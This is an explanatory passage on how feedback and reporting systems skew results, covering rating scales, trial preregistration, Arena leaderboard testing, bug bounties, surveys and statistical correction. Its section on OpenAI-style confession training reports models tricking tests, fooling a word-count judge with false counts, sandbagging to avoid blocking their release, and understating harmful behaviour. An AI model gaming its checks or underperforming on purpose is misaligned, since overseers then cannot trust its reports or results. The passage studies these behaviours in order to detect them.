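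Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which can't suspend their licences, so they don't have to trust the agency that can. NASA's system is good at revealing hazards, but nobody knows what share of events pilots report, so the number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer. AI has no established equivalent. California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but it doesn't give a developer immunity for reporting its own incident.

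### Changing what the top rating means

If people give five stars to anything acceptable, a platform can reword the scale. Garg and Johari analysed a 2018 trial on the same freelance marketplace, which asked employers an extra, optional question after each job and kept the answers private. One randomly chosen group rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Other groups chose from six phrases, ranging, for example, from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired". Each group contained nearly 10,000 employers.

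Employers gave fives in 80.6% of ratings on the numeric scale, but used the top phrase in at most 35.8% of ratings on the verbal scales. They still leaned towards praise on the verbal scales, but could choose among several positive phrases.

The phrases were also more informative about the freelancers. Employers rehired freelancers they had called their best at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for those they had given a five. This is partly because fewer freelancers received the top phrase, but that selectivity is useful because a five no longer singled out exceptional people. Telling one group of employers that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score made no detectable difference, perhaps because the question was already private.

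Ratings on the verbal scales didn't rise noticeably during the 90-day trial. But among employers who gave at least ten ratings, scores rose gradually, by perhaps one point after 100 ratings. The benefit of verbal scales may therefore fade on a platform with many long-standing customers. No AI developer appears to have published a comparable trial of chatbot feedback.

### Making praise slower

The music app Piki, which requires a rating for every song, made praise take longer to give than criticism. From February 2021, users had to listen to a song for three seconds before they could dislike it, six before they could like it and twelve before they could super-like it. Shahout and colleagues compared the six months before and after the change. Users became more negative, and the habit of liking every song largely disappeared.

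Ratings also became somewhat more informative about the songs. When other people's average rating of a song was one standard deviation higher, a user's own rating was 0.06 points higher before the change and 0.11 points higher after it, on a scale from 0 to 2. The user's general generosity still mattered more, at about 0.28 points per standard deviation.

Piki then randomly assigned users to like buttons that unlocked after three, six or nine seconds. The longest delay reduced likes, but mostly because people who had waited nine seconds were willing to wait three more to give a super-like. A timer can also add its own bias, because an impatient listener who enjoys a song can move on sooner by disliking it. Piki's recommendation algorithms learn from these ratings, so this remedy has been tested on an AI system's feedback, though not on a chatbot's.

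### Registering an evaluation before running it

An evaluator who decides whether to publish results after seeing them can hold back bad ones. With *preregistration*, the evaluator records the test and the planned analysis before running anything, so others can notice if the results never appear.

Medicine provides some evidence that registration works. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials funded by one US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the main US registry opened, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

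Venues for AI research did not require preregistration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that they should. It cites research in which scientists said preregistering made their projects longer and more stressful, though they still recommended it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they had committed to that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

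*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first ran 11 set-ups on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered a final protocol and a rule for choosing future models. They later applied the protocol to six models released after that date, so they could not have chosen a set-up to suit those models' results.

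Researchers still amend registered plans. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of model rankings, logged 147 amendments. The researchers kept every negative result and stopped and redid four faulty runs. A public log lets readers check whether the amendments favoured a particular result, although few will read all 147.

Registration also fails if someone runs the test privately first, or registers ten tests and publishes one. Catching this requires a registry that lists abandoned tests and someone who checks it. Reuel and colleagues left commitments made before a test out of their evaluation cards, which draw on published material, and assigned them to separate registries. Reporting laws and embedded evaluators also reduce a developer's control over disclosure.

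### Arena's rules on private testing

"The Leaderboard Illusion," which counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena, proposed two compulsory measures. Arena would keep the score of every submitted variant permanently visible and limit how many variants a company could test before a launch. The limit would apply to the whole company because outsiders can't verify the size or type of a model they reach only through the company's interface.

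Capping the number of variants reduces the error. If variants are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes, the best of 27 scores about 13 points too high, while the best of three scores about 5 points too high. Publishing every score leaves the winner's score unchanged but lets readers allow for luck, for example with the bootstrap correction. It also reveals models that a company has abandoned. Publishing only the number of variants and the spread of their scores would reveal less but still allow a rough correction.

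Arena has adopted neither measure. Under its current policy, developers can test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated cap, and receive the results privately. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during its test, but Arena completes every test of a public model and publishes the score.

In September 2025, Arena introduced a broader but vaguer version of the "provisional" label it had promised earlier that year, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary", even if the developer tested only one variant. It removes the label after "enough" fresh votes but doesn't specify a number, whereas the promised threshold was 2,000.

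The number matters because Arena may list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the winner's score would start about 22 points too high. After 2,000 more votes, it would still be about 7 points too high. Arena could avoid this by discarding the earlier votes. It restarted a count in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, though it gave no reason in its log.

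The policy is stricter about models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This addresses the problem with Llama 4, whose entry on Arena was an experimental variant.

### Paying people who find faults

People complain more readily when they have something to gain. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011, US buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of eBay's 44 million sales but opened disputes on 1%. Buyers therefore left no negative feedback in at least 61% of disputes. They can get a refund through a dispute but gain nothing from leaving negative feedback, which Digitopoly notes can lead to harassment or a lawsuit.

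A *bug bounty* is a reward for outsiders who find and report a flaw, usually in a product's security. AI developers have used bounties for several years. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, including Anthropic's but not Google's or OpenAI's. The number of compulsory questions ranged from 4 to about 20.

Rules on which reports are accepted can also turn people away. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that these channels existed. The team therefore built a single form, with six required questions, that can send a report to several developers and databases at once. Security researchers tried it on flaws they had already found,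 which tested whether the form was usable but not whether it would bring in more reports.

Developers can offer bounties for social harms too. In 2021 Twitter held a contest for evidence of bias in the algorithm that cropped users' photos. The winning entry, which earned $3,500, showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. A bounty is useful for finding faults, but because it pays only for faults, the number of reports depends on the size of the prize and is a poor measure of average quality.

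Employees can earn much larger sums. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. An employee of an AI company could qualify by showing that the company had misled investors, but not just by showing that a model was unsafe. SB 53 provides no awards. Even if it did, 30% of its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be $300,000, which might not make up for losing a job and shares at a leading AI company.

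*Prediction markets* let sceptics profit by betting against a claim. Suppose a contract pays $1 if other researchers reproduce a published finding. If it trades at 70 cents, someone who doubts the finding can bet against it for 30 cents and collect $1 if the attempt fails. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran such markets on 41 psychology findings. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 71% of them. Prices implied an average 55% chance of replication, but only 39% of the findings replicated. Traders could bet against a finding as easily as for it, so the prices were probably too high because the traders themselves were too optimistic.

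Similar markets exist for AI. Polymarket has offered bets on which company will lead Arena's leaderboard. A sceptic can bet against a company, but the bets pay out according to the published score, so a trader who correctly believes that private testing has inflated the score makes no money from being right.

### Rewarding models for admitting faults

Penalizing wrong answers gives a model a reason to admit ignorance, and OpenAI has tried to give models a reason to admit misconduct too. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method in which the model answers the user and then writes a separate *confession* about whether it followed its instructions. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method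 to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained from the offence.

They argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of properly solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Training will favour tricking the tests. Suppose the model could also trick the confession's judge half the time. An honest confession still earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

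OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the failure rate among cases of misbehaviour would be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

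Another experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. Training mostly replaced expressions of uncertainty with clear admissions when the model had misbehaved, and changed little when it had behaved well. Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In many of these cases, the confession disclosed the wrong answers but not that the model had given them to stay below a score that would prevent its release.

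Models without such training are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked how they would behave. Their direct answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, and they understated how often they would do something harmful. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement, but the answers then seemed to describe assistants in general rather than the particular model.

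Rewarding admissions could also encourage false ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which nobody had trained to show the faults in question. For each of four traits, such as inventing citations, the model falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. If a model misbehaved in 5% of cases and always admitted it, but also confessed falsely in 20% of the others, only about one confession in five would be true. OpenAI's method reduces this risk by scoring honesty instead of counting admissions, but the protection depends on the judge's accuracy.

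OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer its developer's questions honestly but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

### Asking instead of waiting

A shop that keeps a list of its customers can survey a random sample of them instead of relying on those who write in. In the shop example, 932 of the 1,000 buyers said nothing. If the shop phones 100 of these at random and all of them answer, on average 58 will be satisfied. Applying that share to all 932 gives about 540 satisfied buyers. Adding the 60 satisfied buyers who wrote in gives 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

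In practice, some people won't pick up. If 60% of the satisfied buyers answer but only 40% of the dissatisfied ones do, the estimate rises to 69%, which is still too high but much better than 88%.

Airbnb offered review coupons to some guests who had stayed in places with no reviews yet, and the coupon was worth the same whether the review was positive or negative. Holtz and Fradkin report that a $25 coupon raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points. Reaching guests who would otherwise have stayed silent therefore changed the ratings more than protecting guests from retaliation did.

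In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) found that the extra reviews, and the criticism in them, did not change the number of nights sold or improve measures of transaction quality. So a site may gain little from paying for every missing review. If it only wants to know how biased its average is, paying for a small random sample of those reviews is cheaper.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, so it now asks for votes from some people who did not come to vote. It has counted these votes on its leaderboards since May. The prompts in these battles are harder on average and more often about programming.

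The interruptions introduced their own biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. It can't correct for users who skip the vote, so the votes aren't a random sample of opinions even though the chats are chosen at random.

Arena has also changed a measure that recorded failures more readily than successes. Its leaderboard for AI agents used to score how well a model responded when a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes received no corrections and so got no credit. Since September 2026 Arena has assessed every turn that it can judge. In October it made a similar change to its measure of command-line errors, which now uses a language model as the judge. The judge also assesses sessions that went well, but it can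 make mistakes.

### Correcting the figure afterwards

If the shop knows what share of satisfied and dissatisfied buyers report, it can correct its figure by dividing the number of reports from each group by that group's reporting rate. One in ten satisfied buyers reports, so the 60 favourable reports represent 600 buyers. One in 50 dissatisfied buyers complains, so the 8 complaints represent 400. The corrected figure is 600 satisfied buyers out of 1,000, which matches the true figure of 60%.

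This makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few complaints. Three more complaints would lower the estimate to 52%, and three fewer would raise it to 71%. The margin of error is about 18 points, compared with 8 for the uncorrected figure. The weights also have to be right. If the shop believed that 4% of dissatisfied buyers complained, it would count each complaint as 25 buyers and estimate 75%.

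The shop can't work out the rates from the reports, because every row of this table would produce the same 60 favourable reports, 8 complaints and 932 silent buyers.

| Satisfied buyers | Satisfied buyers who report | Dissatisfied buyers who report |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 2% |
| 88% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 6.3% | 16% |

The shop knows only that, of its 1,000 buyers, at least 60 were satisfied and at least 8 were not, so the satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 99.2%. More sales wouldn't narrow this range, because all three numbers would increase in the same proportion.

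The missing information has to come from somewhere else. Dellarocas and Wood got it from sellers' ratings of the same sales. Hui and colleagues ran a survey to find some of the values they needed for their model of eBay. The shop could phone its silent customers once and use the resulting reporting rates for other products, but only if people report on those products in the same way.

Weighting can't recover a judgment that the interface never records. If a chat window offers only a heart, there are no complaints to weight. Weighting also can't separate a sincere five-star rating from one given out of guilt. The closest equivalent tried on AI systems corrects for a judge's error rates, using answers that people have graded to supply the missing information.

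### How people abuse channels for criticism

Making criticism easier also makes dishonest criticism easier. Suppose 1,000 viewers rate a video honestly and 900 of them like it. If 200 people who have never watched it then vote it down, its approval falls from 90% to 75%, but their votes don't add any honest criticism that was missing before. A symmetric channel should record honest praise and honest criticism at equal rates and keep votes like these out.

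Filters can help, but they may also remove sincere critics. In September 2025 Arena began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. This should exclude people who vote at random or try to promote one model, but it could also exclude people with unusual tastes, and readers can't tell how often that happens.

People can also use criticism to threaten others. Some eBay buyers have threatened to give sellers a bad rating unless the sellers refunded them. eBay calls this feedback extortion and forbids it. Sellers need some protection from such threats, but the more proof a site demands before accepting a complaint, the fewer honest complaints it will receive.

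Short sellers can profit from lies. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, who had bet against shares in the technology company Emulex, issued a fake press release saying that its chief executive had resigned and that it was restating its earnings. The shares lost more than half their value within the hour, then recovered most of it the same day after the company denied the story. A court sent Jakob to prison. Solv-Ex's short sellers also made damaging accusations, but theirs were true. Punishing people who invent facts, as the court did, leaves room for critics like these, while a general ban on short selling does not.

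Rewards attract false reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. Someone has to read every report, so a channel can become less useful as submissions increase. Requiring a working demonstration of the flaw would filter out many bad reports, but it would also exclude users who notice a problem they can't reproduce.

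A thumbs-down button lets users rate a chatbot's answer down because it is true but unwelcome. Making the button easier to use would bring in more of these ratings. To train for accuracy, the developer needs judgments from someone who has checked the facts.
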